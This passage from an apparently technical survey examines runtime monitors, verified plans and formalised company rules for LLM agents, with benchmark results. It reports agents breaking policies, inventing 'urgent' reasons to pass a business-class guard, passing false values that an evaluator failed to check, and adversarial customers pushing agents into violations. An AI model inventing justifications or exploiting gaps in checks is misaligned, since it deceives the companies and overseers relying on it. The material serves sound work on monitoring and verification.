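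The monitors differ partly in how far they check ahead. The earlier rules require payment of approved claims and forbid payment of audited ones. Agent-C checks all the rules together, so it should block the opening of an audit on an approved claim. ContrAgent checks each contract separately, so it would apparently allow the audit. Xiao and colleagues test the whole set of contracts for contradictions beforehand, but this pair would pass because the rules conflict only when a claim is both approved and audited.

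### Proving a plan before the first call

A monitor that refuses bad calls one at a time may let the agent reach a state where it can't complete its task. An alternative is to make the agent plan first and to prove the plan correct. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines this approach with a monitor.

In Soteria, the language model writes its plan as a small program of states, tool calls and conditions. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, then checks that:

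- every tool call has valid arguments;
- every state is reachable and the plan can't get stuck in one;
- every path through the plan obeys all the rules.

One of their examples is an airline agent that has to cancel a reservation. Its plan looks up the reservation, calculates the time since booking and cancels if this is at most 24 hours. The airline also requires a check that the passenger hasn't already used any of the flights. No path in the plan contains this check, so the verifier rejects the plan before the agent acts on the reservation. It reports the violated rule, and the model tries again.

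Planning also helps with duties that a monitor can't enforce, such as a rule in the tests that requires the agent to read a file back after writing to it. The verifier can establish that every path to successful completion includes this step. Soteria then checks at the end of the task that no such duty remains unfulfilled.

The proof depends on a description of each tool that states which inputs it accepts and what it returns. If a tool returns something that contradicts its description, Soteria aborts the run, because the proof may no longer apply. Plans also can't contain loops. An expense handler that may send a claim back any number of times would need a limit on how often it can do so, or a new plan for each round.

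In normal mode, the language model can depart from its plan. It sees the remaining steps as a flowchart, and the monitor checks every call against the rules, whether or not the call is in the plan. A strict mode permits only planned calls, which is safer but also blocks harmless requests, such as looking up a second reservation for the same customer. If the model hasn't produced a fully verified plan after eight retries, Soteria continues with the best partial plan and leaves the rest to the monitor. Such failures were rare when the model could build plans from a library of verified standard procedures. In one test, 65 of 68 plans passed with the library, compared with 38 of 60 without it.

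The experiments show that a verified plan does not prevent all violations by itself, because the models kept departing from their plans. On 50 airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini committed 13 violations with an unverified plan and 10 with a verified one, while Gemini 3 Flash committed 27 and 24, respectively. Only the monitor reduced violations to zero.

### What a score of 100 per cent means

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks. The tasks came from airline and shop simulations in the benchmark τ²-bench, where a second language model plays the customer, and from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long computer tasks. Soteria conformed to the rules in 100 per cent of the tasks with every model. The comparison systems were an agent without a monitor, NeMo Guardrails (in which a second language model judges each call), and two rule-based monitors, AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral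 Contracts. None exceeded 93 per cent in any test. Kamath and colleagues also report 100 per cent conformance for Agent-C with five models on every set of tasks.

The monitor's design guarantees these scores if the software has no errors, because conformance means that the trace satisfies the formal rules, and the monitor refuses any call that would violate them. For rules that only forbid things, an agent that did nothing would also score 100 per cent. The experiment tests the implementation, but it mainly measures how often agents break the rules without a monitor and whether they still get their work done with one.

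Strong models break rules fairly often. Without a monitor, Claude Opus 4.6 conformed in 82 per cent of the airline tasks. In tests by Kamath and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 conformed in 93 per cent of ordinary shop tasks, but in only 24 per cent when simulated customers tried to make it break the rules. These customers got the forbidden result in 29 per cent of cases, and in none with Agent-C. There were only 17 such tasks for the shop and 17 for the airline, but for an agent that handles other people's money, this difference matters more than the average over friendly customers.

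The score also does not measure compliance with rules that nobody has formalised or that have been formalised wrongly. He and colleagues corrected some rules and added others while auditing their results, so their 100 per cent score is for the revised rules. One refund rule in Agent-C's tests allows money to go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Its formal version accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card" and relies on the shop's software to check that the card exists. A refund to a non-existent gift card could therefore satisfy the formal rule even though it violates the policy.

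The gap is easier to judge against an outside standard. Xiao and colleagues applied their contracts to 5,435 recorded SOPBench runs that the benchmark classifies as unsafe, and the contracts caught about 75 per cent of them. They attribute the rest to missing rules, since correcting the monitor's most influential input hardly changed the result. The benchmarks' own evaluators score MENTOR well below 100 per cent, which is probably closer to what a company should expect when it first formalises a manual.

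Outside standards can be wrong as well. Anand and colleagues left the SOP-Bench benchmark out of their main results because its evaluator doesn't read the arguments of tool calls. In the benchmark's patient-registration tasks, 68 per cent of the apparently successful runs by an unmonitored Qwen3 contained registration data that didn't match what the agent had looked up.

The result can also depend mostly on which rules are checked. Xiao and colleagues checked recorded τ²-bench runs by Claude 3.7 against 37 rules from the benchmark's policies. No task had four successful runs without a violation. This was almost entirely due to one rule, which forbids writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, 59, 26 and 19 per cent of tasks in the three domains had four successful runs with no violations. A finance department would probably give that rule less weight than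 one about payments.

### Does the work still get done?

The four systems use different measures of success, so only the comparison within each row of this table is meaningful:

| System | Tasks | Agent | Success without monitor (%) | Success with monitor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | shop | Qwen3-32B | 25.5 | 53.3 |
| Agent-C | shop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.5 | 80.5 |
| MENTOR | company operations | GPT-5.4 mini | 62 | 77 |
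| MENTOR | shop | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 26 |
| Soteria | shop | Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.5 | 90.4 |
| Soteria | Toolathlon | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.6 | 18.6 |
| ContrAgent | permitted SOPBench requests | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91 | 90 |

For Agent-C and Soteria, a task counts as a success only if the agent completes it without a violation. MENTOR uses a stricter criterion of five correct runs out of five. ContrAgent's figure covers only requests that the procedures permit, where a monitor can do little except hinder the agent, so a loss of one percentage point is a good result. On the same requests, an agent with the procedures in its prompt succeeded in only 64 per cent of cases. It became too cautious, especially with long procedures. When a second language model judged each call, success fell to 24 per cent.

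Some of the gains for Agent-C and Soteria come from the scoring, which gives an unmonitored agent no credit for completing a task by breaking a rule. On Toolathlon, Soteria increased the number of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 completed without violations, but reduced total completions, including those with violations, from 30.2 to 18.6 per cent of tasks. On the airline tasks, Soteria raised total completions from 64 to 88 per cent.

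Soteria also costs more when it must make a new plan after every message from the customer. An airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about 80 cents, compared with 32 cents without a monitor. On Toolathlon, where one plan per task was enough, the cost fell from 97 to 43 cents because the agent wasted fewer steps.

### Blocking alone or blocking with advice

An agent that is told only that a call is forbidden may repeat it. Anand and colleagues describe a flight-booking task in which DynaGuard, a language model that judges tool calls, refused 50 calls in a row, including harmless searches. It refused them because the agent had not first obtained the user's confirmation, which the manual did not require for those calls. In a task like the Toronto–Chicago trip, AgentSpec correctly refused business class in 13 of 20 runs, but it didn't suggest economy, and 5 runs ended without any flight.

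The closest comparison of the two approaches uses the same procedure to write rules for AgentSpec, which blocks, and for MENTOR, which blocks and suggests a permitted call. On 43 tasks from company operations, the percentages with five correct runs out of five were:

| Agent | No monitor | AgentSpec | MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 28 | 19 | 58 |
| Gemma 4 (E4B) | 56 | 56 | 70 |
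| Qwen3.6 (27B) | 60 | 77 | 70 |

Blocking without advice did not help two of the small models and may have harmed the third. The largest model did slightly better with blocking alone, perhaps because it could find the permitted call without help. AgentSpec and MENTOR differ in more than advice, since AgentSpec recognises events in free text by keywords and MENTOR uses a language model. The scores also vary between sets of runs. In their main results, Anand and colleagues report 45 per cent for Qwen3 without a monitor on nearly the same tasks.

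Soteria's results support the same conclusion. On the shop tasks, AgentSpec reduced the clean completions of Claude Opus 4.6 from 46.5 to 37.7 per cent, while Soteria almost doubled them. But He and colleagues didn't test their monitor without a plan, so their figures don't show how much of the gain comes from the plan's guidance.

Advice helps only if the agent acts on it. In ContrAgent's healthcare tasks, success fell from 90 to 83 per cent because the agent didn't try again after receiving the explanation, although it was free to. Llama 3.1 sometimes repeated blocked calls despite MENTOR's suggestions. MENTOR helped it more by changing its token probabilities, while the stronger models generally did better with written advice.

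A suggestion can also influence decisions that the company wanted to leave to the agent. In the game between handler and traveller, for example, denial is the quickest way to decide a claim that lacks documents, so a monitor that always suggests the next progressing call would suggest denial. The company could add a rule that the handler must ask for the documents before denying a claim, and the monitor would then suggest asking first.

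## How does a written company rule become a formula, and how can the translation fail?

Monitors, model checkers and synthesis tools all work with formulas, but companies write their rules as sentences. Somebody has to translate them, and every proof then applies to the translation. For example, the rule "business class only for urgent reasons" looks easy to formalise. It is shortened from a rule in the travel manual that Anand and colleagues use to explain their monitor, MENTOR.

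### From a sentence to an event

The word "only" makes an urgent reason necessary for a business-class booking. It doesn't make the booking necessary whenever there is an urgent reason, so an implication in that direction would be wrong. The sentence leaves the timing open, but a company would hardly accept a reason that appears after the flight. This suggests the same precedence constraint as for approvals and payments:

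> (¬business) W urgent

Under this formula, one urgent trip permits business class on every later trip in the same trace. The events therefore need a parameter for the trip, and the constraint has to hold for each trip t separately:

> (¬business(t)) W urgent(t)

The designer then has to connect both names to something the monitor can observe. The event business(t) occurs when the agent calls the booking tool for trip t with "business" as the class. No tool call corresponds to urgent(t). MENTOR gets this fact from its labeller, the language model that turns free text into events. Before the agent's first tool call, the labeller reads the traveller's request and writes it down as if it were a tool call. For a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago without a stated reason, the result is:

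> request_travel(Toronto, Chicago, class = business, urgent = false)

The last value is only a language model's reading of a message. If the traveller had mentioned that a customer's production line was down, that value would presumably be "true", and the monitor would allow the booking.

### A wrong formula or a false fact

An improper booking can get through because the formula misstates the rule. Anand and colleagues themselves describe the business-class rule in two ways. In their main example, business class requires both an urgent reason and the absence of an economy seat. In an appendix, the manual forbids business class on flights under six hours unless there is an urgent business need. The two versions disagree about some ordinary trips:

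| Trip | Main example | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| urgent, two hours, economy seats left | forbidden | allowed |
| not urgent, ten hours, economy full | forbidden | allowed |
| not urgent, two hours, economy full | forbidden | forbidden |

Either version can be written as a formula, and a monitor could enforce either one without any violations. If the monitor enforced the version the company didn't mean, its log would not show the mistake.

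A false fact can also satisfy a correct formula. In Anand and colleagues' tests, the booking system's rejection of business class mentioned that an urgent business need was required, which encouraged invented reasons. A trace with an invented reason satisfies the formula, and the existing guards in the tests did not reliably stop it. One guard, Progent, checked only that the class was a permitted value. DynaGuard, the language model that judges tool calls, blocked the invented reason in ten runs and accepted it in two.

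MENTOR suggests the economy flight straight away, so the agent doesn't learn that giving a reason would help. In the one run where the agent invented a reason anyway, MENTOR blocked the booking because the traveller's request didn't include one. But the traveller, who would benefit from the better seat, can still invent a reason, just as the traveller in the expense process can choose a false label.

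The two errors need different repairs. A misstated formula is a mistake in the property P. It affects every case in the same way, and someone can find it by comparing the formula with the policy. A false fact breaks the assumption in A that recorded reasons are real. It may affect a single case, and someone can find it only by examining the reason itself.

A formula can at least restrict where a fact comes from. Soteria, a system by He and colleagues that verifies plans before an agent acts, has a predicate for this. Their refund rule requires the refund amount to derive from an earlier lookup of the same reservation, so the agent can't make up a figure. A travel department could similarly require the urgent reason to come from a record that the agent cannot edit. But the predicate covers only a value's origin. A refund of twice the fare also derives from the lookup, so excluding it would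 take another rule.

### What counts as urgent?

Lawyers call words like "urgent", "reasonable" and "appropriate" open-textured. These words clearly apply in some cases, but in others competent speakers disagree or have no settled view. *The Concept of Law* (1961), by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, gives the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly applies to an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it applies to an electric toy car. Careful drafting reduces the number of unclear cases but can't eliminate them, because nobody can foresee every situation where a rule might apply.

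Ronald Dworkin drew a different distinction in 1967, between rules and principles. A rule either applies or does not, and if it applies, it settles the matter. A principle, such as that nobody should profit from their own wrongdoing, counts in favour of a decision but can be outweighed by another principle and remain valid. By this definition, "business class only for urgent reasons" is a rule with an open-textured condition, even if the company's handbook calls it a principle. The principles behind it are that the company should spend its money carefully and that its employees should arrive fit for work. These two conflict before an overnight flight to a difficult negotiation, and someone has to weigh them.

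A trace either satisfies a formula or doesn't, so a formula can't have weight, as a principle in Dworkin's sense does. Defeasible logic can use priorities to resolve a conflict between norms, but only if a designer has ranked the norms in advance. "Principle-based guarantees" can therefore cover Dworkin's principles only after someone has turned them into rules.

For an open-textured word like "urgent", a company can choose between a definition, evidence and a human decision:

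| Choice | Example | What a proof can then cover |
|---|---|---|
| define the term | the customer made the appointment less than 48 hours before departure | every business-class trip meets the definition |
| require evidence | the customer's written request is in the file | every business-class trip has such a document |
| ask a person | the traveller's manager confirms the urgency | every business-class trip has a confirmation |

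The definition lets the monitor decide every case by itself if it has the correct times. But "less than 48 hours" only approximates "urgent". An urgent repair may fail the test because the customer requested it a week ago, while a routine visit passes if the traveller arranges it late enough. An agent trying to satisfy the traveller could even delay the appointment on purpose to pass the test.

If the rule requires evidence, the guarantee depends on who can produce the document. An agent that can write to the file can invent a document as easily as it can invent a reason. Even a genuine customer request proves only that the customer asked for the visit, and the company still has to decide whether every such request counts as urgent.

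A manager can judge cases that no definition anticipated. The proof then establishes that the manager decided, but not that the decision was sensible. Proving that every traveller eventually gets a booking or a refusal also becomes harder, because it now requires assuming that managers answer. A manager who receives fifty requests a day may confirm them all without reading them.

These choices can be combined. The company could define a few clear cases, for example that a production stoppage is urgent and a preference for more legroom is not, and send everything else to the manager. The monitor would decide the clear cases, and the manager would have time for the others. Past travel claims would show roughly how many cases would be left for the manager.

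### How often do people write the wrong formula?

Even when everyone agrees on what a rule means, the person who writes the formula may make a mistake. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) measured this before language models began to do such work. The study began after a talk on robot planning in which neither the speaker nor an audience with some knowledge of LTL noticed an error in the introduction to the logic. It ran four rounds of surveys over two years. The first, with 90 students, was mainly for finding good questions. The others involved 57 students, 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud.

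Participants translated formulas into English, translated English into formulas and judged whether given traces satisfied given formulas. They made the most errors when writing formulas. In the last three rounds, 47, 28 and 47 per cent of the written formulas were wrong, with the lowest rate among the researchers. When participants translated formulas into English, the error rates were 23, 15 and 24 per cent. These rates probably overstate the errors in everyday work, because Greenman and colleagues selected the questions that had revealed the most misconceptions in the first round.

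The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out an "always". For the travel rule, someone might write "business → urgent", which restricts only the first event of the trace. Experts make this mistake too. De Giacomo and colleagues published an assumption about the manager in the expense process, "request → denied", that also lacks an "always". Many participants also misread "until" as the weak until, which doesn't require the second event to happen.

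A follow-up on finite traces, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues), surveyed students and 24 people connected with a 2023 symposium on LTLf in artificial intelligence. About a third of the formulas that the symposium group wrote were wrong. Although the group had received no introduction to the finite-trace semantics and only eleven described themselves as knowledgeable in LTLf specifically, few finance departments could assemble a better qualified group.

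The most relevant experiment for companies used actual compliance rules. Czepa, Amiri and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic, event processing language and property specification patterns*, gave 215 computer science students in Vienna five tasks about lending, surgery and building renovation. One rule, for instance, allowed only the branch manager to evaluate a loan's risk and sign the contract. Each student was randomly assigned one of three languages: LTL, a query language for streams of events, or a catalogue of patterns such as "a precedes b", from which Declare's templates descend. Three experts graded every answer. The average scores for expressing the intended meaning, in per cent, were:

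| Language | Bachelor's students | Master's students |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | 28 | 31 |
| event queries | 38 | 50 |
| patterns | 50 | 47 |

Participants with at least a year of industry experience also scored only 31 per cent in LTL. The scores are average marks, not the share of formulas that were entirely right. Confidence was a poor guide to correctness, since master's students using LTL agreed that their formalisation was correct in 46 per cent of their responses.

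Patterns helped, but the average mark with them was still only about half. The article by Czepa and colleagues also contains an error of the kind it studies. It presents "(¬activity 2) U activity 1" as a correct translation of "activity 2 must not happen unless activity 1 has already happened". The correct operator is the weak until, because the ordinary until also requires activity 1 to happen, which the sentence does not.

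### Letting a language model translate

Manual translation is slow as well as error-prone. Practitioners told Czepa and colleagues that a compliance rule is often obsolete by the time the software supports it. An obvious alternative is autoformalisation, in which a language model translates natural-language rules into formal ones, but it is hard to tell whether the model translated them correctly.

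Anand and colleagues let language models check each other. Their procedure uses three agents, all of which ran on Claude Opus 5 in the main experiments:

1. The translator reads the manual and the descriptions of the tools, and writes temporal formulas and constraints on arguments.
2. The evaluator invents test traces from the manual and labels each one as compliant or non-compliant.
3. An ordinary program applies the formulas to the traces and reports every disagreement with the labels.
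4. The translator revises the formulas or contests a label by citing the manual, and the evaluator reviews the objection.
5. The orchestrator coordinates the revisions and settles any remaining disagreement by consulting the manual.

The loop stops when formulas and labels agree or when it reaches a fixed number of rounds. Anand and colleagues write that agreement is some evidence of consistency with the manual but doesn't prove that the formulas capture every requirement correctly. They expect ambiguous rules to be especially troublesome. In the travel example, if the translator and the evaluator both read "urgent" as "soon", the formula and the test labels will agree, and the program will report no problem.

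The choice of model to write the rules can matter a great deal. In company operations, an agent based on Qwen3 completed 64 per cent of the tasks correctly in all three attempts under rules from Claude Opus 5 and 68 per cent under rules from GPT-5.5, but only 34 per cent under rules from Claude Sonnet or Qwen3.8. On shop tasks, however, the rules from Claude Sonnet worked slightly better than those from Claude Opus 5. These figures measure the agent's performance under a monitor, so they are only indirect evidence about the formulas.

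He and colleagues use a language model to draft the rules and tool descriptions for Soteria from the policy and the tools' documentation. They then inspect the draft themselves and write missing rules by hand. They also go through the policy clause by clause to make sure that every rule about changing data has at least one formula, if a monitor can enforce the rule from the tool calls. This catches forgotten rules, but a clause can pass the check with a formula that misstates it. Their careful manual review also missed errors that they corrected later, while auditing the results.

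Asking a person only about doubtful cases takes less work. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds each formula through a series of questions to a language model. If the model's confidence in an answer is too low, the question goes to a second model and, if necessary, to the user. The confidence thresholds come from conformal prediction, a statistical method that calibrates them on examples with known answers. The user chooses the success rate, and the theory guarantees it for new sentences that resemble the calibration examples. A high rate for single sentences can still be too low for a whole manual. At 95 per cent, a manual with 40 rules would contain two wrong formulas on average. If the errors were independent, the chance that all 40 formulas were right would be about 13 per cent.

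Two projects from 2026 translate instructions into Cedar, the authorisation language that Amazon's gateway for agents uses. In the first, *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026), a language model writes the policy from the agent's prompt, the tool descriptions and the policy documents. Cedar's tools check the policy for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that can never have an effect. A second language model then judges whether the policy fits the original text.

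Mondl and colleagues tested the method on recorded runs of agents that work with medical records, using a written policy of 88 rules, of which earlier researchers had formalised 23 by hand. The generated policy, which also included some constraints from the earlier researchers' software, blocked 94 to 100 per cent of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record, even when the task was harmless. Mondl and colleagues interpret this as better coverage of the policy, but they don't report how many of the blocked runs an independent reader would also consider violations. A policy that prohibited all changes would have blocked 100 per cent. They warn that overly strict policies lead developers to switch off the protection.

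*AutoCedar* (2026) measures accuracy more directly. In 200 cases with a reference policy, 89 per cent of its policies were logically equivalent to the reference, compared with 66 per cent when the same model wrote the policy directly. AutoCedar first derives a formal target from reviewed material and links each part of it to a source sentence. The model then repairs the policy against this fixed target, using counterexamples from Cedar's analysis tools. In a second test, with access requests from healthcare, education and conference management, AutoCedar could express 85 per cent of the requests and decided 99 per cent of those correctly. Direct generation could express 80 per cent but decided only 43 per cent of those correctly. These results are encouraging, but 11 per cent of policies in the first test were wrong, which is still a lot. Cedar rules also concern single requests, and rules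 about the order of events may be harder to translate.

Rules could also come from sources other than text. Calvanese and colleagues suggest in their workshop paper that algorithms could infer norms from the traces of well-behaved agents. Such traces show what people usually do, which may differ from what they must do. If nobody in the data ever flew business class on a Sunday, an algorithm can't tell from the traces alone whether the company forbids it.

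### What can be checked?

Several automatic and manual checks can find errors in a specification before anyone relies on it. The travel rule shows what each check catches and misses.

A consistency check tests whether any trace satisfies all the formulas together. It would reject one of the formulas that participants wrote for Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, which required a light to stay on forever until it went off. But it would accept "nobody ever flies business class", as well as the travel rule with either version of its exceptions.

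Vacuity checks detect formulas that hold for a trivial reason. For example, if the formula refers to the class "Business" but the booking tool uses "business", the triggering event never occurs and every trace satisfies the rule. An algorithm can detect this by searching the model for a trace in which the rule makes a difference. The check would miss a formula that applies to the wrong trips, as long as the formula applies to some trips.

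Test traces can reveal such errors if someone labels them correctly. They are most useful where two plausible formulas disagree. For ordinary LTLf formulas, an algorithm can compare their automata and produce a trace that one accepts and the other rejects. For the two versions of the business-class rule, the head of travel might be asked whether an employee with an urgent reason may fly business class for two hours while economy seats are available, and can answer without reading a formula. People also seem to make fewer mistakes when judging traces. In the follow-up by Greenman and colleagues, the symposium group misjudged about 8 per cent of them, far below its error rate for writing formulas. However, if both candidate formulas contain the same mistake, no trace that separates them will expose it.

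To check coverage, someone confirms that every clause of the policy has a formula and, ideally, that every formula has a source in the policy. MENTOR stores the source sentence with each rule, which makes the second check easier. Neither check helps with unwritten norms that everyone in the company follows.

A specification can pass all these checks and still differ from what the organisation meant. The checks compare formulas with other formulas, a model, a finite set of labelled traces or a list of clauses, all of which people or language models produced by interpreting the policy. The organisation may not have decided what "urgent" means in some cases. *AutoCedar* produced a policy that satisfied the formal requirements in all 221 tasks when a benchmark supplied those requirements. The 89 per cent result comes from the test of how well it captured the intended policy.

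The standard used to judge a specification can itself be wrong. SOP-Bench's evaluator, for example, doesn't check the arguments of tool calls. In the patient-registration tasks, the simulated registration tool also ignores these arguments and returns the correct stored result for the patient, so an agent can pass on a false insurance status and still receive full credit. Anand and colleagues found mismatches between the values the agent looked up and those it passed on in 48 per cent of the apparently successful runs by an unmonitored Llama 3.1. With MENTOR's written advice, no successful run had this defect, because one of MENTOR's rules compares the two sets of values.

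## What can be guaranteed when an agent's behaviour is known only statistically?

A monitor with a correct formula can stop every payment that lacks an approval, but it can't check whether the approval was sensible. It also can't detect that a language model copied 84 euros from a receipt for 48, or make the model finish on time. A company can usually establish only how often the agent judges well, reads documents correctly and finishes on time.

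### Why nobody can write down the agent's transitions

Model checking needs a transition function, which gives the possible next states for every state of a system. Tuan and Sanyal (2026) write in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* that agents built on language models lack well-defined transition functions. Strictly speaking, such a function exists, because the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. But the state is the entire text, including every receipt and message, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different texts of only ten tokens. Providers of commercial models usually keep the weights secret, and even someone who had them could not list the texts that lead to a wrong approval.

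The alternative is to describe the agent by a few states and estimate the probabilities of moving between them. A proof is then possible, but it applies only to the estimated model.

### A Markov chain for wrong payments

A Markov chain consists of states and, for each state, the probability of moving to each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the process got there.

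Suppose an expense process has three steps. A reading agent copies the amount from the receipt, a checking agent compares the two, and a manager approves the payment. The company estimates that:

- the reading agent copies a wrong amount in 4 per cent of claims;
- the checking agent overlooks a wrong amount in 10 per cent of cases;
- the manager overlooks one that reaches the desk in 50 per cent of cases.

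If a claim stops as soon as somebody notices the error, only one path leads to a wrong payment, and its probability is

> 0.04 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.002

That is one claim in 500, but the result depends on the accuracy of all three estimates. If the 10 per cent comes from 50 test cases with five oversights, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 22 per cent. The probability of a wrong payment could then be between 0.07 and 0.44 per cent, even if the other two estimates were exact.

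The estimate can also be wrong because it comes from the wrong cases. The chain needs the checking agent's failure rate on claims that the reading agent got wrong, which may be much higher than its rate on all claims. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 6,000 retail and financial tasks through two copies of Mistral Small 24B, with the second receiving the first one's output. The second copy failed 37 per cent of all tasks, but 92 per cent of those that the first had failed. A model from another vendor, used in place of the second copy, still failed 87 per cent of those tasks, which suggests that some were hard for both models. These agents handed work on instead of checking it, so the figures don't apply directly to a checking agent. But if the checking agent overlooked 92 per cent of the wrong amounts, the company would make a wrong payment in 1.84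 per cent of claims, nine times as many as it calculated.

If a process contains a loop, the probability of an error can be found by solving an equation. When claims with a detected error go back to the reading agent, 3.8 per cent of claims start again, so the probability x of an eventual wrong payment satisfies x = 0.002 + 0.038x. This gives 0.21 per cent, hardly more than without the loop. However, the equation assumes that the error rate is still 4 per cent on the second reading, and a model that has misread a blurred receipt once will probably misread it again. If the error rate for repeated readings is 80 per cent, wrong payments rise to 0.83 per cent. The designer can add a state for "misread before", but somebody then has to estimate its probabilities too.

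Process analysts often start from a Petri net with weighted transitions. Leemans, Maggi and Montali (2023), in *Enjoy the Silence*, convert such nets into Markov chains if the number of tokens in each place is limited. Their method covers steps that leave no entry in the log, such as an agent's internal retries. Because of these steps, infinitely many runs can produce the same trace. To find the probability that a trace satisfies a temporal rule, they combine the net with the rule's automaton, much as in ordinary model checking, and compute how likely the process is to finish in an accepting state.

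### Choices that have no probability

A Markov chain can model the traveller's choice between "customer-facing" and "internal" only if someone knows how often travellers choose each label. A Markov decision process leaves such choices open. In some states an agent selects an action, and the probabilities of the next state depend on that action.

Suppose internal claims skip the checking agent and go straight to the manager. The probability of a wrong payment is then 0.04 × 0.50, or 2 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent on the other route. A model checker computes the worst and best values over all strategies. It can therefore evaluate statements in PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic), which attaches a probability limit to a temporal formula:

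> P≤0.01 [ ◇ wrong payment ]

This means the probability of a wrong payment is at most 1 per cent, whatever strategy the traveller follows. It is false here, because a traveller may label every claim internal. A company that checked only the average over last year's labels might have concluded it was true.

Probabilities also change what a company can prove about endless returns. If the handler returns each submission with probability 0.3, independently of earlier rounds, the probability of n returns in a row is 0.3ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. A decision therefore comes eventually with probability 1, although an endless trace of returns remains possible. But a language model that receives the same poor documents again may well return them again, which would make the 0.3 wrong from the second round on.

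### What clean test runs establish

A company can run the whole process many times and count violations instead of modelling the steps. Suppose it draws 3,000 claims at random, lets the agent handle each one independently, and finds no violation. If the true violation rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.001, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the violation rate is about 0.1 per cent. A rate at that bound would still mean about 1,000 violations in a million claims.

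With a single violation in the 3,000 runs, the bound would be 0.16 per cent. The company would need about three million runs without a violation to lower the bound to one in a million, and no finite number of runs would lower it to zero.

*AgentAssay* (2026) presents a method for testing agents whose results vary between runs, and connects the test results to formal contracts. An agent passes if the lower confidence bound on its success rate is at least the required rate. The paper concludes that an agent that passes fulfils its contract at the required rate, apart from an error that shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. Its version of the contract also limits how far the agent's behaviour may drift over time, but the proof sketch does not cover that limit.

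The calculation is valid only if the team fixes the number of runs beforehand. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that it fails if a team monitors the results and stops when they look good. They offer a certificate that remains valid no matter when the team stops, and in their tests it wrongly certified a system in at most 4.7 per cent of cases, against an allowed 5 per cent. A similar problem arises if a team tries twenty versions of a prompt and keeps one that passes. If every version had a violation rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance that at least one completes 3,000 runs without a violation would be about 64 per cent.

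### Fifty steps at 99 per cent

Long processes need very reliable steps. If each of 50 steps succeeds with probability 0.99, independently of the others, all of them succeed with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. For the whole process to succeed in 99 per cent of cases, each step would have to succeed in 99.98 per cent.

If the steps cannot be assumed to fail independently, a 99 per cent success rate at each of the 50 steps implies only that between 50 and 99 per cent of claims go through without an error. The figure is 50 per cent if no two steps fail on the same claim, because 50 times 1 per cent of claims then fail somewhere, and 99 per cent if all the steps fail on the same hard claims. Overlapping failures make a chain of steps more reliable than the product of the success rates suggests. When a second agent checks the first agent's work, however, overlapping failures make the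 pair less reliable than the product of their error rates suggests.

Recovery can compensate for many failures. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives the example of a session with 100 steps, each with a 99 per cent chance of success. If the steps are independent, all of them succeed in only 37 per cent of sessions. If a recovery mechanism repairs 95 per cent of the violations in time, at least 95 per cent of sessions contain no unrepaired violation. This second figure holds even if the steps are not independent, because it comes from adding up the failure probabilities. But recovery helps only where a repair undoes the harm. An agent can rewrite a rude message to a traveller before sending it, but it may be unable to get back a payment sent to the wrong account.

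### When the sample no longer applies

A bound on the error rate calculated from 3,000 claims applies to future claims only if they come from the same source and the same system handles them. Suppose the agent misreads 0.05 per cent of domestic receipts and 2 per cent of foreign ones. If 1 per cent of receipts are foreign, its overall error rate is 0.07 per cent. If the company opens an office abroad and their share rises to 30 per cent, the rate becomes 0.64 per cent, although the agent hasn't changed.

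Some failures affect one group of cases every time. Tuan and Sanyal describe an agent that a Vietnamese bank ran in the background to screen new customers. It processed 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a misconfigured rule dropped the diacritics from Vietnamese names. A sample with few such names would have given little evidence of how the agent handled them.

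Model updates are harder to notice, because a provider can replace the model behind an unchanged name. The old runs are then no longer evidence about the agent in use. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore restrict each certificate to the model versions, mix of tasks and arrangement of agents they used to obtain it.

Adversarial users deliberately break the assumption by looking for claims on which the agent fails. In the shop tests by Kamath and colleagues, an unmonitored agent that rarely broke the rules with ordinary customers broke them in most of the adversarial tasks. A tiny failure rate on random claims offers little protection once a traveller finds a wording that works and shares it with colleagues. A deployed expense agent faces all three changes, so its owner would have to keep drawing random claims for human review and separately test the agent against people who try to deceive it.

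### Contracts that hold with a given probability

Bhardwaj adapts contracts from software engineering to such agents. A contract lists conditions for starting, constraints on states and actions, and recovery measures. Hard constraints, such as a spending limit, allow no violation. Soft ones, such as a professional tone, allow brief lapses. An agent satisfies the contract with parameters p, δ and k if:

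- with probability at least p, it violates no hard constraint during the session;
- with probability at least p, whenever more than a share δ of the soft constraints fail, it recovers within k steps.

Bhardwaj gives both conditions as PCTL formulas, so that a model checker could verify them if someone supplied a finite Markov decision process that approximates the agent. The second condition strictly needs the richer logic PCTL\*, because it places one temporal operator inside another without a probability operator between them.

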